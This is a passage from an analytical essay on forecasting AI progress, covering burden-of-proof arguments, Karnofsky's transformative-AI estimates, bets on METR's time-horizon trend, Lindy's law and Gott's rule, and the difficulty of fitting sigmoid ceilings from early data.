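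The extrapolator also needs evidence that would have looked different if the trend were about to end. Norton describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass if it were false. A few more points on the exponential are a poor test of whether the ceiling is far away, since a sigmoid with a much nearer ceiling could also have produced them. An estimate of how much of a crucial input remains is a better test, because it should come out low if the end is close.

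A good forecaster would also say what will eventually stop the growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* does this for a scenario far more extreme than METR's line, in which AI systems improve AI and growth becomes faster than exponential. It examines how long each round of improvement takes and concludes that the faster-than-exponential phase would probably end when the rounds can't get any shorter. People who doubt the scenario can still argue about how short a round could be, and the answer would change the forecast. An extrapolator who has only a fitted line gives them no comparable assumption to check.

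## The view that neither side bears a burden

Forecasters, unlike courts, don't have to reach a verdict. They can assign probabilities to a trend continuing or stopping. About a dozen METR employees did this in an informal poll on where the time horizon would stand at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Someone who thinks 68% is too high can answer with 40% and explain why, and neither estimate is accepted by default if the other side offers no argument.

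The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford made the general case for this view in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007). Outside court, people often want only to raise or lower each other's confidence in a claim, and it may not matter whether that confidence reaches a particular threshold. A benchmark chart can make a doubter a little more worried, and a good objection can make an extrapolator a little less sure, without either of them having to prove anything.

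### What people mean by a burden

People who argue about the burden of proof may be asking who should speak next, what to believe in the meantime, or how much evidence they need before they act.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Dialectics* (1977), described one burden that stays with whoever made the opening claim and another that passes between the two sides as they answer each other. If an extrapolator cites METR's trend line as evidence that AI will manage a month's work by 2028, the doubter must reply. If the doubter then points to a shortage of training data, the extrapolator must respond in turn. This keeps the discussion going, but whose turn it is to reply has no bearing on whether AI will manage a month's work.

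What to believe in the meantime is a matter of presumption. The philosopher Douglas Walton treated a presumption as something people accept provisionally so that they can move on, leaving anyone who disagrees to rebut it. A presumption can be useful without being probable. Courts, for example, presume that defendants are innocent even if most of them are guilty. But Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how long the trend will last, so he needs grounds for thinking that it predicts well and can't simply propose it as a rule of debate.

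How much evidence someone needs before acting depends on how harmful a mistake would be. People insure their houses against fire without expecting a fire. Someone who doubts the extrapolation could have to respond next in the argument, have the more accurate forecast, and still have good reason to take precautions in case that forecast is wrong.

### Karnofsky's case against a heavy burden

Four years before METR introduced its time horizon, Holden Karnofsky asked in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) how good a forecast of AI has to be before people should take it seriously. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. By transformative AI he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and he had in mind systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of such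 AI arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Many people's first reaction is that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinarily good arguments. Karnofsky called the reaction reasonable and said he had shared it, but he wanted to know what justified it. When a founder says their startup will be the next Google, listeners are sceptical before they hear any details because almost no startups become Google. The claim therefore starts with a low probability, and the founder has the burden of supplying enough evidence to raise it. Karnofsky looked for the equivalent starting probability for AI and found several, which differ enormously.

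The heaviest burden falls on Karnofsky's claim that there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the starting probability is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answered that this is not an ordinary century. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history, and anyone who expects billions of years of civilisation must accept that we live very near its beginning. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, the chance of it happening in any one of them is about 1 in 1,000. He conceded that his estimate was still roughly a hundred times higher than this, and so carried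 a real burden of proof.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the size of that burden. Raising the claim's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence about 175 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast artificial general intelligence using almost no information about the technology. He considered how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. His method extends an old puzzle about how to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson applied similar reasoning to an unbroken run of failures. If people had been failing for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. But the field dates only from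 1956, so the next few decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to get from Davidson's figure to Karnofsky's. A value of 8 means the evidence is eight times as likely if AI arrives by that date as if it does not.

| Arrival by | Davidson's best guess (range) | Karnofsky | Strength of evidence needed |
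|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | About 50% | About 7 |
| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | About 67% | About 8 |

Karnofsky described Davidson's probabilities as not much lower than his own, and concluded that evidence about AI itself had no enormous burden to overcome. His description is accurate for 2036 but understates the gap for the later dates. His conclusion still seems fair, because evidence of strength 8 is not unusual. A positive medical test is that strong if the test comes out positive for 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. Davidson was also estimating artificial general intelligence, and AI might transform the world without being fully general.

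Doubters have a better argument from economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas the AI that Karnofsky described might raise growth to 100% a year or more. There was no sign of acceleration when he wrote, and he acknowledged that this made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But he pointed out that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history, and that one Open Philanthropy model that projects this acceleration forward gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warned against treating the model as a forecast, and noted that researchers still dispute whether growth accelerated steadily or jumped from one rate to another.

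He gave less weight to the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. Expectations were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but he thought the early 1980s boom was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. He was also suspicious of objections that would apply to any momentous claim. Some people may really live in the most important century, and they would be wrong if they followed a rule of always dismissing the idea.

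### What readers objected to

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that AI could transform this century without making it the most important one, since even bigger changes might follow. This helps extrapolators because a forecast of transformative AI then doesn't have to start from odds of 1 in 1,000 or worse. Karnofsky agreed that the claims differ and said he had given them separate probabilities. Another reader compared his forecast to the many religious movements that have expected a sudden end to the existing order. Karnofsky thought this concern was much like the general worry about people who believe their own cause is supremely important.

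Magnus Vinding, who had published his own reasons to doubt a growth explosion, thought the essay had missed the best ones. The world economy was growing by about 6% a year in 1965 and has doubled three times since, but it now grows by only about 3%. Vinding could find no precedent for this, because growth had normally sped up over three doublings. He added that computer hardware was improving more slowly and that each researcher was producing fewer new insights.

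Karnofsky agreed that these points mattered. He wrote that if economic trends were all he had to go on, he might put the chance of a growth explosion this century at 5–10%, and that he went above 50% only because of analysis of AI itself. But he denied that Vinding's reasons created a "super-high" burden of proof. Vinding replied that he wasn't sure what "super-high" meant, but that his reasons did create "a fairly high" burden.

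The two sides had come to agree on many of the facts, and their dispute was partly about which adjective to use. Karnofsky's percentages are more informative than an adjective. Raising a probability from 5–10% to 50% takes evidence that is 9 to 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a critic can ask whether his evidence about AI is that strong.

### What a precaution requires

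Meteorologists use a simple rule to advise people who can pay to protect themselves against bad weather. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, which will otherwise happen with probability *p*. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, so the precaution is worth taking when that is more than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose that a government could spend $1 billion on protecting hospital computers, and that this would prevent $20 billion of damage if AI became capable of certain cyberattacks within two years. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 1/20, or 5%. An extrapolator puts the chance at 78%, and a doubter puts it at 30%. Even if the doubter's figure is correct, the government should buy the protection, so the extrapolator is right about the spending despite having the worse forecast. If the protection cost $16 billion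 instead, the threshold would be 80%, and the doubter would be right to oppose it even if the extrapolator's 78% were correct.

This example treats it as certain that attackers will use the capability and that the protection will work. If attackers would use it only half the time, the doubter's 30% becomes 15%. If the protection would prevent only half the damage, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. Assumptions like these can matter more than the dispute about the trend. Davidson's 8% for artificial general intelligence by 2036 would exceed a 5% threshold, but if the feared loss would follow in only half of those cases, the probability of the loss is 4% and the precaution isn't worth taking.

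In the companion essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky imagined a sceptic who distrusts the small, like-minded group of people discussing the subject and would rather postpone the decision until hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a consensus, as they have on climate change. Karnofsky agreed that the group was too small and insular, but thought AI might arrive before such a field had time to form. He also argued that ideas get more scrutiny once people take them seriously, so acting on a mistaken forecast could be a good way to find the mistake. He was willing to accept some risk of fooling himself because people who always wait for a consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem.

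His point about time fits the rule, because waiting is risky if the loss could happen in the meantime. But if a precaution would work just as well next year, waiting for another year of data may save the government from buying something it doesn't need. The hope of attracting critics is a good reason to publish a forecast, but a much weaker reason to spend billions acting on it.

A critic could object that the rule lets whoever imagines the largest loss set the agenda. If *L* is a million times *C*, the threshold falls to one in a million, and hardly anyone can show that a probability is lower than that. People could then demand money to prevent almost any disaster by describing it as bad enough.

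A defender of the rule can reply that more extreme disasters are usually less likely, and that people who warn of them need evidence for both the probability and the size of the loss. The calculation should also include losses caused by precautions. Halting AI research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay medical treatments that would have saved many lives. This is a good answer for the probabilities that people usually dispute in AI forecasting, since an 8% or 30% chance can justify a cheap precaution even if the possible loss is far smaller than the end of the world. It is less convincing when the probability is too small to estimate, and then it seems reasonable to ask the person raising the alarm for some evidence before spending anything.

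### Betting on the trend

People who disagree about a probability can bet on it without either having to persuade the other. In 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth bet Daniel Kokotajlo that METR's time horizon would level off before it reached 8 hours. Kokotajlo expected it to reach 8 hours by 2027. This appears to be the same $250 bet that the LessWrong commenter with the spring example described as a bet on slower-than-exponential growth.

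Wyeth expected progress to stall at tasks somewhere between 4 and 16 hours long, because they would require an AI to develop a sophisticated model of the problem. Another participant replied that this might be true of people, but that an AI might be able to retrieve a stored solution to a similar problem. When METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at around 5 hours, Wyeth wrote that he would probably lose the bet. He conceded after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. At Kokotajlo's request, the money was to go to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Wyeth also wrote that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though not only because of METR's measure. He said he was moving towards research that could produce results sooner.

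The bet tested Wyeth's forecast but not other doubts. One participant doubted that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence but was willing to bet on Kokotajlo's side. They expected the models to keep improving where they were already improving, for as long as companies could keep increasing computing power and data. Wyeth's loss is not evidence against that view. Someone who says only that there is no good reason to expect the trend to continue has made no prediction to bet on.

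Bettors also have to agree on what would count as winning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis of Anthropic's prediction about "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Its author thought the prediction would probably fail, but first made it precise enough to test. Doubters sometimes volunteer such terms. According to the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by the start of 2026. The list included an AI scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and a company using $1 billion worth of hardware to train a single model. Barnett and Besiroglu had to say what they thought wouldn't happen, without having to explain what would slow AI down.

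*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a much larger wager. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession won't count. The parties agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics someday include AI systems.

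MacAskill wins $40,000 if explosive growth happens and loses $10,000 if it doesn't, so the bet pays off for him on average if the probability of such growth is above 20%. If he thought the chance was 30%, he would expect to gain $5,000 on average, even though he would also expect to lose the bet. Moll should accept only if he puts the chance below 20%. They can both accept the terms while agreeing that explosive growth will probably not happen.

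The 20% is a betting price, however, and may not match anyone's real belief. Money could be worth less to the winners in an economy growing that fast, because they might already be much richer. It would be worth nothing to someone who expected AI to kill them before the bet paid out. People with such expectations would want better odds than their probabilities alone suggest. The parties agreed to adjust the payments for inflation, but that doesn't remove this problem. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

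### Where the first number comes from

Anyone who states a probability or accepts a bet had to start from some initial probability. That starting point matters little if the evidence is strong enough or the decision is easy. Suppose two people start at 10% and 50%, and both then see evidence that multiplies the odds by 8. They end up at 47% and 89%, so both should take a precaution that is justified at any probability above 5%, without having to settle whose starting point was right. But if the precaution is justified only above 60%, only the second person should take it, because of where they started.

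Doubters and extrapolators who stop talking about burdens can therefore end up having the same argument about the default. Lindy's law doesn't settle it, because people can apply the law to different things. Applied to METR's time horizon, it gives AI an even chance, within about seven years, of completing software tasks that would take a person more than 30 working years. Many people would call a system that could do this artificial general intelligence. But researchers have failed to build artificial general intelligence in the 70 years since 1956, and applying the law to that record gives them only about a 9% chance of succeeding in the next seven years.

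## How long to expect a trend to last when its causes are unknown

Both of these estimates come from one formula. If something has lasted for a time *t* and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will last at least *x* longer is

*t* / (*t* + *x*)

Researchers who have failed for 70 years have a 70/77, or 91%, chance of failing for another seven, and so a 9% chance of succeeding in that time. A trend that has lasted seven years has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more, so its chance of ending sooner is 22%, the figure Alexander quotes. Explaining why a trend should follow this pattern is harder than calculating the odds.

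### The Berlin Wall

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account of the reasoning. Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he assumed that it came at a random point in the Wall's life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. The Wall would have 24 years left if he had come at the start of that middle half, with a quarter of its life over, and two years and eight months left if he had come at the end, with three quarters over. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

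The same assumption leads to the formula. Let *T* be the total lifespan. If the present is a random moment, the fraction that has already passed, *t*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing will last at least *x* longer if *T* is at least *t* + *x*, which means the fraction is at most *t*/(*t* + *x*). Since every value of the fraction is equally likely, the probability of this is *t*/(*t* + *x*).

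Gott published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which estimated how long the human species will survive. The Copernican principle is that observers should not assume they occupy a special place. In its usual form, Gott's rule gives a 95% chance that something's remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age.

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests of these intervals. On the day Gott's first paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway, and all 40 that had since closed did so within the predicted limits. Of 312 world leaders whose cases he could decide, 295 (about 95%) left office within theirs. The intervals held about as often as predicted, but they are very wide. A seven-year-old trend would be expected to last between about two months and 273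 years longer.

### Two geysers

Alexander explains the idea with geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about them reads on a sign that one last erupted 100,000 years ago. If it erupted in the next hour, the visitor would have arrived in roughly the last billionth of the wait between eruptions, an extraordinary coincidence. A second geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, so the formula gives it a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting within the next hour. Gott credits Monton and Kierland with an earlier version, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers and finds a clock in front of each one.

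For AI, Alexander replaces the eruption with a change in the trend's shape. His middle estimate for the time until the next change is the time since the last one.

### Whether seven years is the mean or the median

Lindy's law is older than Gott's paper. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) traces it to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians and Lindy's Deli. Mandelbrot wrote that a person's past work would continue "on the average" for an equal additional amount, which is a claim about the mean. Others state the law as a claim about the median, the point that the thing has an even chance of outlasting. Ord shows that the two versions are incompatible, so anyone who uses the law has to choose between them.

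Both are cases of a more general formula, the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting at least *x* longer is

(*t* / (*t* + *x*))^*a*

A larger exponent *a* makes a long future less likely. Gott's rule sets *a* = 1, which gives a seven-year-old trend a median remaining life of seven years but an infinite mean. The mean is infinite because the probability of very long lifespans falls too slowly. The trend has a 1% chance of lasting more than 693 further years and a 0.1% chance of lasting more than 6,993, so each tenfold range of lifespans adds about as much to the mean as the one before.

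For the mean to be seven years, *a* has to be 2. The median then falls to about 2.9 years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%.

Alexander uses both versions. He states the law in terms of what happens "on average" and expects AI's trend to continue "on average" for another seven years, which suggests the mean. But he refers to the median in his geyser passage, and his 22% is correct only for the median version. The most charitable reading is that he meant the median throughout and used "on average" loosely. Even so, a doubter who takes Mandelbrot's wording literally can say 40% and still follow Lindy's law.

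We have no special reason to prefer either exponent for AI. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies the law to signals from alien technology and leaves the exponent variable, so that long-lived technologies can be more or less common.

### When the clock starts

The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander counts from 2019, which he says most people choose somewhat arbitrarily as the start of the present era, but he also thinks AI has improved dramatically since at least 2017. He describes the starting point as the last time the trend changed shape, which suggests a third date. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen faster since about April 2024, so by that measure the trend was about two years old when he wrote in May 2026.

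| Clock starts | Chance of a change within two years, *a* = 1 | Median time left, *a* = 1 | Chance of a change within two years, *a* = 2 | Median time left, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18% | 9 years | 33% | 3.7 years |
| 2019 | 22% | 7 years | 40% | 2.9 years |
| April 2024 | 49% | 2.1 years | 74% | 10 months |

The 2024 figures support doubters less than they seem to, because the change in 2024 was an acceleration and the formula gives the chance of another change without giving its direction. If a slowdown and a further acceleration were equally likely, the 49% would include only about a 24% chance of a slowdown, which is close to Alexander's original figure. Nobody has shown that the two are equally likely, but a doubter who measures the trend's age from an acceleration can't assume that the next change will be a slowdown.

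Someone who dates the trend from 2024 should also use the faster growth since then. At METR's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024, the time horizon would rise from 16 hours to 170, about a month's work, in ten months. With *a* = 1, a two-year-old trend has about a 71% chance of lasting another ten months. The older, slower trend had a 78% chance of lasting long enough to reach the same level, so the choice of starting date matters much less when forecasting whether the trend will reach a given level than when forecasting whether it will last until a given date.

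Counting only the time since the last change discards the earlier record. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) use that record in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. They assume events happen at a constant but unknown rate, and derive the same formula with an exponent that depends on how many past events the forecaster counts. Their example is earthquakes in Chile of magnitude 8 or above. A forecaster who knows only that the last one was seven years ago should give a 52% chance of another within seven and a half years. Adding the two before it, which extends the record to 12 years, raises the chance to 62%.

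For AI, a forecaster could count two events in seven years, the trend's start in 2019 and its acceleration in 2024. The method in the earthquake example then gives a 22% chance of another change within two years. But Sevilla and Erdil generally recommend adding one imaginary event to the count, which avoids an inconsistency when the record contains few events or none. That raises the exponent to 2 and the chance to 40%, nearly double, because the record is so short.

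### A bet on six dogs

Caves thought a rule this general had to be wrong. He accepted that a visitor to a wall of unknown age can think it equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life. But Gott knew that the Berlin Wall was eight years old. According to Caves, learning this should rule out lifespans shorter than eight years and leave the visitor's other expectations about walls unchanged. The forecast then depends on those expectations, not on the random timing of the visit.

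Gott's formula fits this reasoning only if the visitor began by believing that, among things that last a year, half last two years, a quarter last four, and so on at every scale. In a second paper, also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) accepted the rule as the "best bet" for someone who, like the visitor to the geysers, can't identify any time scale on which the thing might end. But Caves thought people can usually identify such a scale, especially for human institutions, because managers, audiences and fashions change within a generation.

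To make his point, Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department, and in 1999 he offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Gott would win $2,000 if the dog reached twice its age and lose $1,000 if it didn't. By Gott's own rule, he had an even chance on each dog and could expect to gain $3,000 in total. He declined, saying he didn't bet, and all six dogs died too soon for him to have won anything. Gott answered that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his rule should be applied to a random dog or to all 24. Caves took this as an admission that the rule works only for somebody who doesn't know the dog's age.

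Ord explains how Gott's tests could succeed even though Caves was right about the dogs. Suppose we guess, in every year of everyone's life, that each person will live as long again as they already have. Half of the guesses will be too low and half too high. But nearly all the guesses for children will be too low and nearly all those for pensioners too high, so the method is reliable on average but bad for almost any particular person. People who apply the law to AI want to know how long a single trend will last, and they think they know its age, so Gott's success with leaders and plays gives them little reassurance.

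### Why survival can be evidence

Ord offers a better foundation, which doesn't require assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment. It uses the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still going will end.

Suppose that half of all trends have a 50% chance of ending each year, and the other half have a 10% chance. A new trend faces an average risk of 30% in its first year. After seven years, fewer than 1% of the fragile trends survive, compared with 48% of the durable ones. A trend that has lasted that long is therefore almost certainly durable, and its risk for the next year is about 11%, even though the trend itself hasn't become any stronger.

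Real trends could have many different hazard rates. Ord shows that if the rate is constant but equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the result over long periods is Gott's formula, with *a* = 1. Alexander wrote that he didn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. Given Ord's result, it could mean that the trend has the same unknown chance of ending every year, and that this chance may be very close to zero.

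The last condition matters because if the risk can't fall below some known minimum, further survival eventually stops being a reason to expect the trend to last longer. Suppose that wars, recessions and political decisions together create at least a 10% chance each year that AI progress will end. Its chance of lasting another 20 years is then at most 12%, compared with 26% under Gott's formula.

### Trends that use up their fuel

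People often restrict Lindy's law to things that don't age. A book can stay in print for centuries, but a 90-year-old can expect fewer remaining years than a 20-year-old. A trend that uses up money, electricity and training data seems more like a person than a book in this respect, so doubters can argue that its age is a reason to expect it to end sooner.

Ord found that the law can still hold for things that age. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to age but its level is unknown, surviving is still evidence that the thing is probably one of the sturdier ones. Its expected future still lengthens with its past, but with *a* = 2 instead of 1. For AI, this again gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years. If the hazard rises with the square of age, the exponent is 3 and the chance is 53%. The effect disappears only when the hazard rises exponentially or faster, as it does for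 people in later life.

AI's use of resources may well belong in that last group, because it has grown by multiplication. Suppose AI developers double their total use of some limited resource every year, and nobody knows how much of it exists. It then makes sense to put the amount they have used into Gott's formula, instead of the number of years. In two years the total will be four times what it is now, so the chance that the supply lasts that long is 1/4. The chance that the trend ends within two years is therefore 75%, however long it has already lasted.

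Extrapolators can reply that this version would have done badly so far. Starting in 2020, it would have given the trend an even chance of surviving each year, or a 1 in 64 chance of reaching 2026. The ordinary version, applied to a one-year-old trend in 2020, would have given it a 1 in 7 chance. The trend lasted, so the evidence favours the ordinary version by about nine to one. One explanation is Lizka's argument that AI doesn't depend on any single resource, because new drivers take over from exhausted ones. The objection that extrapolators are answering is stronger for resources that are hard to replace, such as electricity, than for training data, which companies have learned to generate.

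### Who asks, and when

Commenting on Gott's forecast for human spaceflight, a reader of the blog Centauri Dreams (2012) objected that people are more likely to ask where they are in a timeline at some points than at others. Gott accepts this in some cases. He wouldn't use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come specifically to see its beginning.

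With AI, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Few people ask when a trend will stop until it is large enough to excite or frighten them, and by then much of its life may be over. Suppose people ask only in the second half of a trend's life, and are equally likely to ask at any point in that half. A seven-year-old trend then has a 44% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is two years and four months.

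This objection is serious for Gott's derivation but weaker for Ord's. A forecast based on hazard rates already covers only trends that have lasted seven years, so looking only at survivors doesn't bias it. The objection still works if people notice trends because they are large and larger trends are closer to ending, but then it is another form of the argument about resources. The objection also weakens the extrapolators' nine-to-one advantage. If people began with hundreds of possible trends, a few would last by luck even if each had a 50% chance of ending every year, and people would now be discussing those few.

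### Using what people know

Alexander applies the law while "ignoring everything we know", but people do know something about AI. Ord warns that the purest argument for the law depends on "knowing exactly nothing", and that any further information should change the forecast.

Gott shows how much extra information can narrow a forecast. In May 1993 Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days. Gott's rule gave a 95% chance that he would stay for between 3 and 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and the constitutional limit on terms, combined with the records of elections, deaths and resignations, narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left 2,795 days later. All three forecasts were correct, but only the last would have been much use to someone planning for his departure.

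Caves suggested a formula for people who know a relevant time scale but also think that past success is a good sign. He applied it to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gave the journal a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. Assuming a constant risk of closure and an average remaining life of 60 years reduced the chance to 13%, and a compromise between the two gave 30%.

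For AI, the time scale could be the "few years" of further scaling that Alexander's forecasters expect. If that means an average of four years, a constant risk of ending gives a 39% chance that the trend ends within two years, and Caves's compromise gives 30%. Someone who distrusts these forecasters may still find 30% more reasonable than 22%, since ignoring them completely is also a judgment about how much they know.

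Additional information can also support extrapolating the trend. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule exaggerates the chance of an event when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. An investor who has seen signed contracts for the next two years' data centres has such a reason, and could fairly reject the 49% figure obtained by counting from 2024.

### How much of a default is left

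These calculations put the chance of a change within two years between 18% and 75%. A doubter with no model who puts it at 40% or 50% can tell Alexander that they did start from Lindy's law, but with a different exponent or starting date. That estimate doesn't justify concluding "never", because even a 75% chance of change leaves a 25% chance that the trend continues at its present pace for two more years, and a slowdown might not be permanent.

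The law is more useful for very short and very long periods. Across the six versions in the table, the chance that the trend changes within two months is between 2% and 14%, so an extrapolator needs little further argument for a forecast that short. The chance that it continues unchanged for 20 years is at most 31%, and below 1% in the least favourable version, so the burden of proof for a forecast that long is on the extrapolator.

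A forecaster who is 95% sure that the trend will continue over two years, or 95% sure that it will bend, is outside the whole range and owes an explanation. For forecasts within the range, the law can't be used to tell which is better. That requires either data on how long similar trends have lasted or some sign in the trend's own data that a bend is coming.

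## Whether the data can show where a curve will bend

A trend that is about to bend may already be slowing slightly. If forecasters could detect that slowing and use it to predict where the curve will level off, they wouldn't need Lindy's law or any other default. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why forecasters usually can't do this.

### What early measurements contain

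They write every sigmoid in the form

growth of *y* = *k* × *H*(*y*) × *y*

This is the epidemic equation again, with *k* for the initial growth rate, *L* for the ceiling, and a general damping factor *H* in place of 1 − *y*/*L*. For any sigmoid, *H* starts at 1 and falls to 0 as *y* approaches the ceiling. *H* stays close to 1 at first, so early measurements can give an accurate value for *k* but contain almost no information about *L*.

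For logistic curves, a simple rule gives the size of the problem. If *E* is the value that the original exponential would have reached by now, then

1 − *y*/*E* = *y*/*L*

The fraction by which the curve falls short of the exponential equals the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. A curve at 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential. To see the bend at that stage, a forecaster needs measurement errors well below 5% and must know *k* well enough to say where the exponential would have been. Even at the inflection point, the curve is still at half the exponential's value.

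With perfect measurements, three points would identify a logistic curve, because it has three unknowns. But the forecaster would first have to know that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give an example of another kind of sigmoid for which even perfect measurements are no help:

*H* = min(1, 2 − 2*y*/*L*)

*H* is therefore the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2*y*/*L*. Below half the ceiling, the second number is greater than 1, so *H* is 1 and growth is purely exponential. Damping starts at half the ceiling. The table shows three such curves, which all start at 1 and double every period until damping starts.

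| Period | Ceiling of 32 | Ceiling of 128 | Ceiling of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 26 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 30 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 120 | 256 |
| 10 | 32 | 128 | 482 |

Someone could take a million perfect measurements before period 4 without learning which of the three curves they were on.

Early data may not show where growth will bend if the thing that eventually stops it has no effect at the start. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population split into a small group (10% of people) and a large group (90%). In the first, 80% of the large group are immune. In the second, none of the large group are immune, but they take ten days to become infectious instead of one. With suitable immunity levels in the small group, the two case counts match for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. Forecasters who had only the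 counts from that period would have been justified in making the same forecast for both. Limits on electricity supply could affect AI similarly, since they wouldn't slow progress until companies could no longer get enough.

### Where a fitted curve puts the bend

Forecasters can still fit a logistic curve to early data, but they tend to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues found this in another simulated epidemic, where they fitted a new curve each time more cases came in. The error persisted until the true inflection point arrived.

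A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so a fit that puts the inflection at the present also puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. This is a reasonable guess for someone with no idea how high the curve can go, but the true ceiling is often far higher. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think damping is strong from the start. They mention a July 2020 paper that used a logistic model to predict about 14 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, there had been at least ten times as many.

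In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the mathematician John D. Cook tested how much of a logistic curve a forecaster has to see to estimate its ceiling. He generated 16 points with small random errors from a curve whose ceiling was 1, then used standard software to estimate the ceiling from those points. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times for each stretch of the curve.

| How far the data extend | Share of the ceiling reached | Fitted ceilings |
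|---|---|---|
| Well before the inflection point | 12% | The software failed to find a fit |
| The inflection point | 50% | The software failed to find a fit |
| Past the inflection point | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| Further past it | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even with data covering 88% of the rise, some fits put the ceiling 70% too high. Extra points narrowed the range of estimates when the software found a fit, but didn't help it find one from early data alone. One of Cook's readers tried a different statistical method on 10,000 points from the early part of the curve. This method estimated the growth rate to within about 10% but left the ceiling very uncertain.

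In 2020 the engineer Constance Crozier ran a similar test in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, which shows how the best-fitting curve changes as points arrive. The fit was still wrong with more than 40 points, which reached into the middle stretch where growth is roughly linear. It became right only once the data began to level off. Both tests made the forecaster's task easier by using data that came from a logistic curve.

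### How outside knowledge can fix a ceiling

Epidemiologists can better predict where a curve will bend because they know the size of the population. In a simple model, if each patient would infect *R* others when nobody is immune, the epidemic starts to shrink once a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of the population has caught the disease. In a town of 1,000 people, that is 500 people if *R* is 2 and 750 if *R* is 4. Early estimates of *R* for a new disease are often poor, but the predicted number of people infected can't exceed 1,000 even if the estimate is bad.

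Someone who knows the ceiling also doesn't need to identify the exact form of the damping. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends drawing the pure exponential up to the known ceiling, then guessing how far the real curve will lag behind it. The final level is known, though the date of the turning point may still be very uncertain.

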